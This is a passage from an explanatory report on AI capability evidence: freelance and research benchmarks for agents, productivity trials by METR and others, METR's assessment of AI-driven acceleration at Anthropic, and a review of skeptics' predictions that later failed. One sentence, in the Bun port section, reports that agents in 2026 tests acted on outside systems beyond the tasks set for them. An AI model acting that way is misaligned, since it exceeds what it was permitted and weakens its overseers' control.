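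The apparent gains made by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR checked them. GPT-5.5 improved the training speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 would buy 22 hours of a person's time.

The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. In this case the agents could work independently and sometimes succeed, but they ran out of useful ideas sooner than people did. The starting point was very hard to improve because volunteers had already found most of the easy gains. METR describes the human cost as very uncertain.

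### Freelance projects

Outside tests can use real assignments without relying on a company's account of its own staff. The *Remote Labor Index*, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, contains 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Each agent receives the client's brief and files. Human reviewers then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

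At launch, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5 did so on 1.7%. A curve of the type METR uses, with β = 0.6 and GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, would predict about 20% success on 11.5-hour tasks. The difference is evidence that METR's horizons don't carry over to freelance work in general.

Many of these projects require an agent to inspect images, video or three-dimensional designs, so some failures came from weak visual skills or unsuitable tools rather than the length of the work. The launch scores also predate all the 2026 models discussed above, so they don't measure what agents could do a year later. The index's method is still one of the best checks on autonomy, because reviewers judge the finished product by a client's standard.

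### Two unpublished research projects

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research. According to their own account, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they chose two unpublished papers and asked the authors to write down their main research questions. They then gave agents these questions and thousands of dollars' worth of model use. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished.

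Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both submissions, rating their quality 2 and 1 out of 4. The agents had understood the questions and proposed directions close to the authors' own. Their main weakness was that they couldn't tell when they had solved a problem adequately. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave a similar result.

Agents can do well on benchmarks and still fail at research partly because the designers of a test that a program can score have already decided what counts as a solution. Much of research is deciding whether the evidence is good enough, and an agent that stops too soon may produce working code but a worthless conclusion.

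Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge an answer harshly when it differs from their own. But they also know better than anyone where a careless analysis of their question would go wrong. The study is good evidence that agents in mid-2026 had a particular weakness, but weak evidence of how common it was.

### The Bun port

In July 2026, agents directed by one engineer ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in 11 days. A port is a new version of an existing program for another language or system, and this one covered 535,496 lines of code. Even at 500 lines per working day, one programmer would need more than four years to write that much. This result challenges the skeptical view that agents are useful only for small coding jobs.

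Porting a program suits agents unusually well, because an engineer can check the new version against the original. Much of the work also divides into pieces that agents can do separately, so it is more like many short tasks than one four-year task. The engineer could correct or repeat any piece that failed, so the agents could finish a very large job even if they failed often.

During tests in 2026, agents acted on outside systems, including in an incident that METR investigated. This shows that they can keep going well beyond the tasks people set them.

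Neither kind of episode gives a success rate, because calculating one requires counting all the attempts. One successful port of this size would mean a success rate of 50% if people had tried two, but 2% if they had tried 50. Engineers are also much more likely to publicize a port that worked than one they abandoned. Even if the Bun port had been the only attempt, its success would be statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%.

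## What productivity studies in the field show

The engineer who ported Bun got years' worth of code in 11 days, but one project can't show how much AI speeds up ordinary work. Productivity studies try to measure this by estimating uplift, the change in a person's or organization's speed or output from using AI.

Studies of uplift test whether better AI makes people more productive, so they can't confirm or refute claims about how long agents can work alone. A programmer may work much faster with an agent that never finishes a job alone, because correcting a flawed draft can be quicker than writing the code. An agent may also complete nearly half its tasks without help, as OpenAI's did on 2–4 hour research tasks, and still save no time if finding its failures takes as long as doing the work.

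### Why large gains on tasks become modest gains overall

Suppose AI makes a share p of a job s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The speed of the whole job rises by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes half of a ten-hour job ten times faster, that half takes 30 minutes and the other half still takes five hours. The whole job then takes 5.5 hours, which is only about 1.8 times faster. An hour spent instructing the AI and checking its work would reduce the speedup to about 1.5 times.

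| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Overall speed if that share is 10 times faster | Overall speed if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

A small productivity gain doesn't prove that an AI has low capability. An AI that did half of a job instantly and perfectly would only double a worker's speed. A very capable AI may also barely speed workers up if it excels at a part of the job that never took long.

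Skeptics often cite the second point, but the table also gives them reason for caution, because uplift grows slowly while AI can do only a small part of a job, then quickly as the remaining human part shrinks. A company with an uplift of 1.8 today could reach 6.9 if AI took over most of the other tasks, even if it got no faster at the tasks it already does.

### METR's trial of early 2025

The study that skeptics cite most often is a randomized trial by METR. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) tested whether AI tools helped 16 experienced programmers with their normal work. The researchers recruited the programmers through their own professional networks and by contacting active contributors to large open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average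 of five years, and the projects were mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real bugs to fix or features to add, and broke up anything likely to take more than two hours. They predicted how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use generative AI on that task. When it was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their own working time, including time spent on any changes they made after another developer reviewed the code.

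The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, after Becker and colleagues corrected for differences in difficulty. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions.

The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists and machine-learning experts predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Even afterward, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%. That would mean they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but AI had slowed them to about 0.84 times their usual speed, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their error was specifically about AI.

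Screen recordings suggest that the time went to writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing the results. Developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information when they used AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked.

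Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those with experience slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. A better objection to the study is that the setting was unusually hard for AI, because people who have worked on a project for five years need little help finding their way around it. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results were compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon speed up even these developers.

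### The 2026 follow-up

METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. In a February update, METR (2026) reported data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

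Both of these intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a speedup. The first trial's interval, from 2% to 39% more time, slightly overlaps both. METR considers its new estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so the change from 19% slower to 18% faster is not a reliable measure of how much the tools had improved.

Some developers refused to join a study in which they would have to do half their work without AI. Others joined, but between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The omitted tasks are the ones on which AI would save the most time.

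Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI reduces four of them to 30 minutes and doesn't help with the other six, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks that suit AI from the study, the remaining eight would take 16 hours without AI and 13 with it, a saving of 19%, and if the developer withholds all four, AI appears to save no time.

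Developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up mainly on the slow ones, the tasks they did finish would make working without AI look faster than it was. Time was also hard to track because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do some tasks without AI.

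METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the true speedup but are very weak evidence of its size, which is a fair reading. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is not strong evidence of a large speedup, because the developers in the first trial also believed AI was saving them time. Some developers may simply find the work less tiring with AI.

METR has considered changing the design by giving everyone the same fixed tasks or by randomly choosing which developers may use AI for all their work. Randomly choosing developers would stop them from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Amy Deng, in work listed in METR's *Notes*, instead used 5,305 records of METR staff working with the agent Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the time saved. Such records can easily exaggerate the saving because people give agents jobs they would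 otherwise have skipped.

### More code is not the same as more software

Later studies count what programmers produce instead of timing fixed tasks. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that 802 developers were producing pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline rate. A pull request is a proposed code change that other developers usually review before accepting.

That is a large increase, and it comes from far more people than either METR trial. But a pull request can contain anything from a corrected typo to a new feature. Becker and colleagues had criticized earlier studies for counting output in this way, because AI can lead people to write wordier code or to divide the same work into smaller pieces. In their own trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of predicted work but finished the tasks more slowly, so counting only lines of code would have made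 them seem more productive.

In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

The formula for overall speed would predict roughly this gap between the first two figures if coding were only a limited part of the work. A 180% increase means 2.8 times as much coding. If coding had taken about 36% of the effort behind a release and nothing else had become faster, coding 2.8 times as fast would produce 30% more releases. The rest of the effort could include design, review, testing and deciding what to build. Some of the extra code may have been trivial or never used, so this calculation shows only that the two figures are compatible.

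People didn't download more software overall, which is good evidence that more coding had not yet led to wider use of software. Skeptics can also argue that the additional releases were not worth much, but the flat downloads are weaker evidence for that. The number of users and the time they have for new programs may not grow just because programmers work faster, and a program that replaces an equally popular but worse one adds value without adding downloads.

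Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR draws a more optimistic conclusion from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa accepts that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, but he argues that if each line is as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output.

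A common formula from economics shows how eight times the code could mean only twice the research. If C is the amount of code, R is the amount of other work and p is coding's share of the effort, then:

output = C^p × R^(1 − p)

If coding was a third of the effort and the other work stays constant, eight times the code multiplies output by 8^(1/3) = 2. The multiplier is about 2.8 if coding was half the effort and about 1.5 if it was a fifth. The result also depends on code having kept its value, which the 47% increase in METR's own trial gives reason to doubt. Kwa presents the conclusion as his opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

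Surveys avoid the problem of counting code but depend on people's judgment. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work, which is a better question than how much faster they worked, because finishing a trivial job quickly adds little value. The 349 respondents gave median estimates between 1.4 and 2 times, though METR warns that there are reasons to doubt increases of that size. Nobody knows whether people still overestimate as much as the developers in the 2025 trial did, but if these respondents did, the true figure would be between about 0.9 and 1.3 times.

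### Novices in a biology laboratory

Programming is unusual because AI can do the work itself and a computer can check much of it. In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helped 153 novices with laboratory biology. They found no significant difference on the main outcome between novices with AI and those without it.

Language models do well on written biology tests, but lab work also requires handling equipment and noticing when an experiment is going wrong. Text answers can only partly help with these tasks, so a high test score may not mean that a model helps much in the lab. This possible gap is relevant to the skeptics' case.

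The trial could still have missed a real effect. If the two groups were equal in size and 10% of novices succeeded without AI, a trial with 153 people would have at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the success rate to about 27% or more. It could easily miss an increase from 10% to 15%, which might matter a great deal if the task were dangerous. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it can't rule out substantial uplift from the models of late 2026.

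### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's researchers are at the opposite extreme. They know their tools well, use models that nobody else has, and work on problems that can be tested by computer. METR examined their work from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data.

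METR compared the recent and earlier rates of improvement in Anthropic's models instead of running a trial. According to the summary Mowshowitz quotes, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Staff described a much larger effect on their own work. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because an individual's gain is not the same as faster progress for the company.

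The claim is extreme, because to become 12 times as productive at the same mix of work, a person would have to hand AI the tasks that used to fill at least 92% of their working time, even if AI did them instantly. Staff may instead have been thinking of the tasks on which AI helps most, or counting work they would not otherwise have done. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

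But a 12-fold gain for individuals and a twofold gain in progress could both be true. Training a model takes many experiments that must run on limited computing power, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for the results.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, which is different from doing 80% of the research. If progress is twice as fast as before and the causes simply add up, AI added 0.8 times the old rate, and progress without it would be 1.2 times that rate. AI would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If AI's share were half, that figure would fall to about 1.3. METR calls its estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

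The findings are also more about assistance than autonomy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers reported early signs that this could change soon.

### Objections to the Anthropic estimate

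The most important objection is that METR measured the acceleration with a benchmark index. If benchmarks overstate general ability because developers train on similar tasks, an index made from benchmarks does too. Anthropic's AI tools might be especially good at producing training problems that a program can check. Index scores would then accelerate more than the models' usefulness. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" for this reason.

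The comparison also depends on how fast Anthropic was improving before October 2025. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow, and Naam argues that much of the later acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. Suppose Anthropic's scores had been rising by 10 points a year while the field's rose by 14, and Anthropic's then began rising by 19. The new rate would be 1.9 times Anthropic's earlier rate but only about 1.4 times the field's.

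METR's other calculations do not rule out this explanation. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across methods. METR reportedly says the figure may be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first explanation would make the estimate of 1.9 times too high, and the second would make the comparison with other developers misleading.

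Much of the acceleration also comes from models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz, who finds the report convincing, concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Adding more unreleased models raised the estimate from Anthropic's earlier 1.7 times to METR's 1.9 times.

The economists Imas and Garicano trace much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs but, according to Naam, leave open how much came from AI. On this view, Anthropic may be progressing faster mainly because it is buying more research inputs.

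METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. This addresses only one version of the economists' explanation, because companies also spend money on experiments, data and staff. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* mentions increased hiring as another possible cause. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since the money Anthropic spends on running its own AI agents is both an input and a use of AI. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how much Anthropic spent on each input and how fast its teams progressed with different amounts of AI.

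### The missing evidence

Outsiders can't make that comparison. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Xataka reports that the missing material includes estimates of acceleration in training, forecasts for future models, the analysis of several possible bottlenecks, and the breakdown of progress among computing power, data and algorithms. Readers would need that breakdown to judge Imas and Garicano's explanation.

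Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and contrasts them with the data OpenAI has published.

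The company's reason and the criticism are both plausible, but in either case readers can't assume that the hidden data strengthens METR's case. Mowshowitz infers that it does, and he may be right, but METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

There is some reason to trust METR's judgment, despite its known worries about AI. Mowshowitz says that its team had not expected much acceleration. METR was also willing to contradict Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration.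 This independence makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, but it can't replace evidence that others could check.

### Which results still apply

The studies differ so much that their headline numbers are not rival estimates of one quantity.

| Study | Models | People | Outcome | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | February–June 2025 | 16 experienced developers | Time per task | Random assignment of tasks |
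| METR's follow-up | Late 2025 | 57 experienced developers | Time per task | Random assignment, but developers withheld tasks |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | 153 novices | Success at laboratory biology | Randomized trial |
| He and colleagues | July 2026 or earlier | 802 developers | Pull requests | Comparison with a baseline |
| Demirer, Musolff and Yang | September 2026 or earlier | Software developers | Coding activity, releases and downloads | Counts of output |
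| METR at Anthropic | Up to October 2026, some unreleased | Anthropic's staff | Growth of a benchmark index | Comparison with earlier progress |

The 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. It was measured with tools that are more than a year old, and METR thinks the same kind of developer was probably faster with AI by early 2026. Citing it as evidence of what AI does for programmers today is the same mistake as citing a saturated benchmark. The biology result is also out of date as a measure of what current models can do for novices.

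The developers' misjudgment of their own speed will probably remain relevant, because it has more to do with people than with models. With better tools, developers who believe AI speeds them up may now be right, but the tools don't show them how long a task would have taken without AI. Working with several agents at once probably makes this harder to judge. The size of the error may also have changed, so dividing today's self-reported speedups by 1.5 would not reliably correct them.

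The gap between activity and finished work doesn't depend much on the age of the models. Demirer, Musolff and Yang observed it in 2026, more than a year after the developers in METR's study wrote more code while working more slowly. Better agents could narrow the gap by taking over review, testing and planning, so the 30% rise in releases is not a permanent limit. For now, the amount of code a company produces is poor evidence of how much more it achieves.

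None of these studies combines current models, random assignment and a direct measure of useful finished work. Random assignment is also becoming harder, because it requires some people to work without AI, and those who gain most from AI are the least willing to do so.

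## Capability limits skeptics predicted, and what happened

Because the field studies leave so much open, both sides also argue from the past. Defenders of the charts point to many things that skeptics thought AI couldn't do and that it soon did. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner recalled that a few years earlier most people had considered coding, difficult mathematics and college exams "impenetrable walls" for AI. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his lesson from the past decade, "never bet against deep learning" (the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data). This record matters mainly for the sixth premise, that the trend will continue, because skeptics have previously expected it to stop.

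### What counts as a failed prediction

A fair test needs a prediction made before the result was known that names something observable, such as a score or the answer to a question. Readers should also judge the prediction by its own wording, not by a headline or an opponent's paraphrase. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus complained that the blogger Scott Alexander had described him as claiming that AI's failures "prove" purely statistical AI is a dead end. Marcus said the word "prove" was Alexander's, not his own.

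Lists of failed predictions also tend to mix claims that need different tests:

- "Current systems can't do this" describes the present. If a later system succeeds, the claim was still true when the skeptic made it.
- "This method will never do this" fails as soon as the method succeeds once, but no amount of waiting can confirm it.
- "No AI will do this before a given date" is the easiest to score, because the deadline settles it either way.

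In many of their best-known statements, skeptics describe what current systems can't do and suggest that the method is to blame. When later systems succeed at the same tasks, the description is still true of the earlier systems, but the explanation becomes less likely.

### Marcus and Davis's tests of GPT-3

In August 2020, Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3, OpenAI's newest language model, by giving it the starts of stories to continue. In one story, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the table's owner cut the door in half with a table saw.

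*GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review, concluded that the model learned correlations between words "and nothing more". It acknowledged that GPT-3 got the juice question right when a longer prompt presented it as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, but a user couldn't know in advance which wording would work. It argued that more data would make the text more fluent but not the system trustworthy.

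Alexander gave the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 in June 2022. In *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022), he scored it 4.5 out of 6 on the prompts the original GPT-3 had failed. The newer version now took the legs off the table. It also got between five and seven right out of nine prompts that Marcus had used in January 2020 to expose the failings of GPT-2, the model before GPT-3.

*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) raised the suspicion that OpenAI had corrected the published examples by hand, because GPT-3 now gave the same sensible answer every time to a question about a meaningless correlation. It had earlier given varied and absurd explanations. Alexander checked for such corrections by trying a similar example alongside each original prompt, and found no sign of them.

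His result still overstates the improvement, because it starts from a list of failures. Marcus and Davis (2020) published all 157 of their tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, and judged 71 answers successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. They ran most prompts at two settings, one that always gave the most probable continuation and one that allowed some randomness. GPT-3 had failed at least two of the six prompts at one setting but passed them at the other. On one of these, it suggested taking the table apart. Some of the newer model's gain on those two prompts could therefore be luck.

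Marcus and Davis had discouraged researchers from using the collection of tests to measure progress and called the totals "essentially meaningless." They had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped any that the game handled well. Their warning also applies to citing the 70 failures as a measure of how bad GPT-3 was.

The article described GPT-3 accurately. Its explanation is weaker, because within two years a larger and further trained model of the same general kind got most of the examples right. Alexander stressed that this didn't prove Marcus wrong, since an update could also fix one embarrassing habit in a 1960s chatbot without making it intelligent. But he argued that none of the published examples had identified the ability that language models supposedly lack.

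Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis could find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed. Both thought particular mistakes would disappear and new ones would turn up, but they disagreed about whether this would ever end without a different kind of AI.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

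Marcus's critics most like to quote the title of his March 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Many readers took it to mean that progress was about to stop. If that was the prediction, it was badly wrong. GPT-4 came out a year later, and every gain described in the earlier sections on mathematics, coding and puzzles came after the essay.

Marcus made a weaker claim in the text than in the title. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns. Scaling means improving models by giving them more data and computing power. He cited research from Google and its AI company DeepMind in which larger models became more fluent but not more truthful, and improved less on reasoning and common sense. He also pointed out that scaling laws, which relate a model's size and data to how well it predicts text, are only observed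 regularities and might not last.

Marcus hedged his prediction with both "may" and "perhaps", so no result could refute it, and he can't claim it as a successful forecast. His evidence on reasoning can be checked, and it has held up poorly because models have improved most at reasoning. His warning that larger models might not be more trustworthy has held up better, because agents in 2026 still often fail at delegated work.

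Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence, which is a fair description of much of it. But nobody can test that claim until someone either builds such a system or gives up, so it doesn't help predict what AI will be able to do next year.

The same argument returned in August 2025, when the release of GPT-5 disappointed many users. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, a reply to an editorial by Marcus, conceded that GPT-5 was only a small step beyond OpenAI's previous best models. GPT-5 was still on trend and far better than the original GPT-4. People who compare each model only with the one released a few months earlier will often see a plateau, even when a comparison over two years shows a large gain.

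### LeCun's table

Yann LeCun made a much bolder claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. Everyone knows that if you push a table, an object sitting on it will move too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, even one as powerful as a hypothetical "GPT 5000".

This is a clear prediction about a method, so one success is enough to refute it. Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4 handled such questions easily a year later. GPT-4 isn't a perfect test, because OpenAI had also trained it on images, and LeCun had by then put the example into words in the interview. But five months after LeCun spoke, a text-only version of GPT-3 had already solved a different problem in Alexander's test, how to get a table through a doorway, which also depends on everyday physics that people rarely write down.

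LeCun's reason for his prediction therefore looks wrong, or at least too strong. A model can learn the rule from many stories in which people carry trays, bump into desks and spill coffee, even if no sentence states it.

LeCun's wider argument doesn't depend on the table example. He thinks a machine needs to learn how the world works from something like vision, because text contains too little information. According to The Decoder, he has since compared the roughly 30 trillion words a language model might read with the 10^14 bytes of visual data a four-year-old has taken in. The amounts are similar, but the child understands gravity and there are still no robots that can clear a dinner table. Answering a question about a moving table has become easy for AI, but clearing one has not. If LeCun had predicted in 2022 that household robots would lag far behind chatbots, he would have been right.

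### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and a colleague tried to expose GPT-3's limits by asking it absurd questions. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published by The Economist in June 2022, Hofstadter concluded that the model had no sense that its answers were nonsense. He thought people were impressed because they asked it easy questions whose answers were already in public text.

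Others replied that GPT-3 was just following its prompt when it answered nonsense questions. A presentation published by the National Academies includes a different prompt, which describes GPT-3 as a bot that answers "Nonsense" to such questions. A user of the forum LessWrong reported that, with a similar prompt, GPT-3 could often tell nonsense questions from sensible ones.

Davis (2022) suspected that the prompt was only teaching GPT-3 to reject anything unusual, so he tested the model on odd but meaningful questions. This is the right control, because a model that rejects every strange question isn't distinguishing absurd questions from meaningful ones.

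A later discussion in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* notes that ChatGPT apparently got Hofstadter's examples right, but it and similar models still often made things up. The examples became obsolete within months, though a milder form of the weakness behind them remained.

Hofstadter had limited his claim to the networks of the time and left room for other designs, so ChatGPT didn't refute him, but he still changed his mind. In a 2023 interview discussed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, he said that AI's progress had shaken some of his core beliefs and that he feared it would soon eclipse people. This change of mind by a lifelong skeptic shows how far events departed from his expectations, but it doesn't measure what the models can do.

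Hofstadter had already made one wrong prediction. In 1979 he wrote that a computer would need general intelligence to play championship chess, as a reader of Marcus's newsletter pointed out. Programs later reached that level without general intelligence, by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. Skeptics can be wrong about whether a machine will pass a test and still be right that passing it requires less than people think.

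### Bets with deadlines

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, was known for never having lost a public bet. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his economics midterm, he bet the forecaster Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn A's on his exams by 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A. Caplan gave it a new midterm in case the first had leaked, and it got an A on that too. Aschenbrenner counts this as Caplan's first loss.

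Conditions favored Caplan, the skeptic, who wrote the questions, graded the answers himself and gave AI six years. He mistook the D for a sign that better grades were far off, when AI was improving quickly. However, an economics exam has the same weak construct validity as the bar exam.

Alexander's post on GPT-3 came out of a similar bet. A reader called Vitor thought that image generators would keep garbling detailed scenes, such as a figure with a particular object in a particular place, because getting these right required something close to general intelligence. The bet was for three years. Alexander claimed victory after three months, but withdrew the claim when Vitor and others objected that the pictures didn't meet the terms. He won in 2025, when a newer OpenAI model met them.

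Marcus has a bet of his own still open. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk $100,000 that AI wouldn't manage at least three of five tasks by the end of 2029:

- Follow the plot of a film.
- Follow a novel.
- Cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Musk never accepted the bet, but Marcus's list is a good forecast because it names tasks and a date. OpenAI's Lean proofs come close to meeting the last item, at least for some proofs. The Bun port was far longer than the program Marcus described, though an engineer directed it and the agents had an existing program to copy. Cooking looks like the task AI is least likely to manage by Marcus's date.

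### Forecasts with numbers

A stated probability shows how surprised someone should be by the outcome, while a bet shows only which side they took. Forecasting tournaments have the further advantage that everyone answers the same questions in advance.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a forecasting tournament with specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier tournaments. One question was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students, by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the AI specialists 8.6%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold.

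An event given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so one such result doesn't prove bad judgment. But the specialists made a smaller error of the same kind. The result is also hard to dismiss as ordinary test-taking, because the problems are new each year and people graded the proofs.

Mathematicians underestimated AI too. When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of its problems. Terence Tao, who had seen some of the hardest ones, expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, a set of even harder research-level problems.

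| Date | Problems | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Original set | Under 2% |
| December 2024 | Original set | 25% (OpenAI's figure for o3) |
| July 2025 | Tier 4, 50 problems | About 5% |
| September 2026 | Tier 4, corrected set of 43 problems | 97.6% |

The last two figures come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), which reports that GPT-6 Astra then solved the only problem no AI had yet solved. That was 22 months after Tao's comment.

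The two Tier 4 scores aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the original Tier 4 was faulty, and every fault made a correct answer impossible, only 29 of its problems could be solved. The best models of July 2025 solved two or three, which would be about 9% of those 29 instead of 5% of the full set. The corrections therefore explain very little of the rise to 97.6%.

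OpenAI's access to FrontierMath is a better reason for suspicion, since Astra is OpenAI's model. But Astra scored 97.6%, missing only about one problem, so it must also have solved nearly all of any problems whose solutions Epoch had withheld. Tier 4 is saturated, and the problems still open on Epoch's Erdős benchmark are now a harder math test.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its standing panel of AI experts to forecast the top score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The best models had scored 0% on that section in mid-2025. The panel forecast 14%, and the actual top score was 33%. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

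Few of these people were campaigning against AI. They expected it to progress but underestimated how much it would.

### Whether scale or added tools passed the limits

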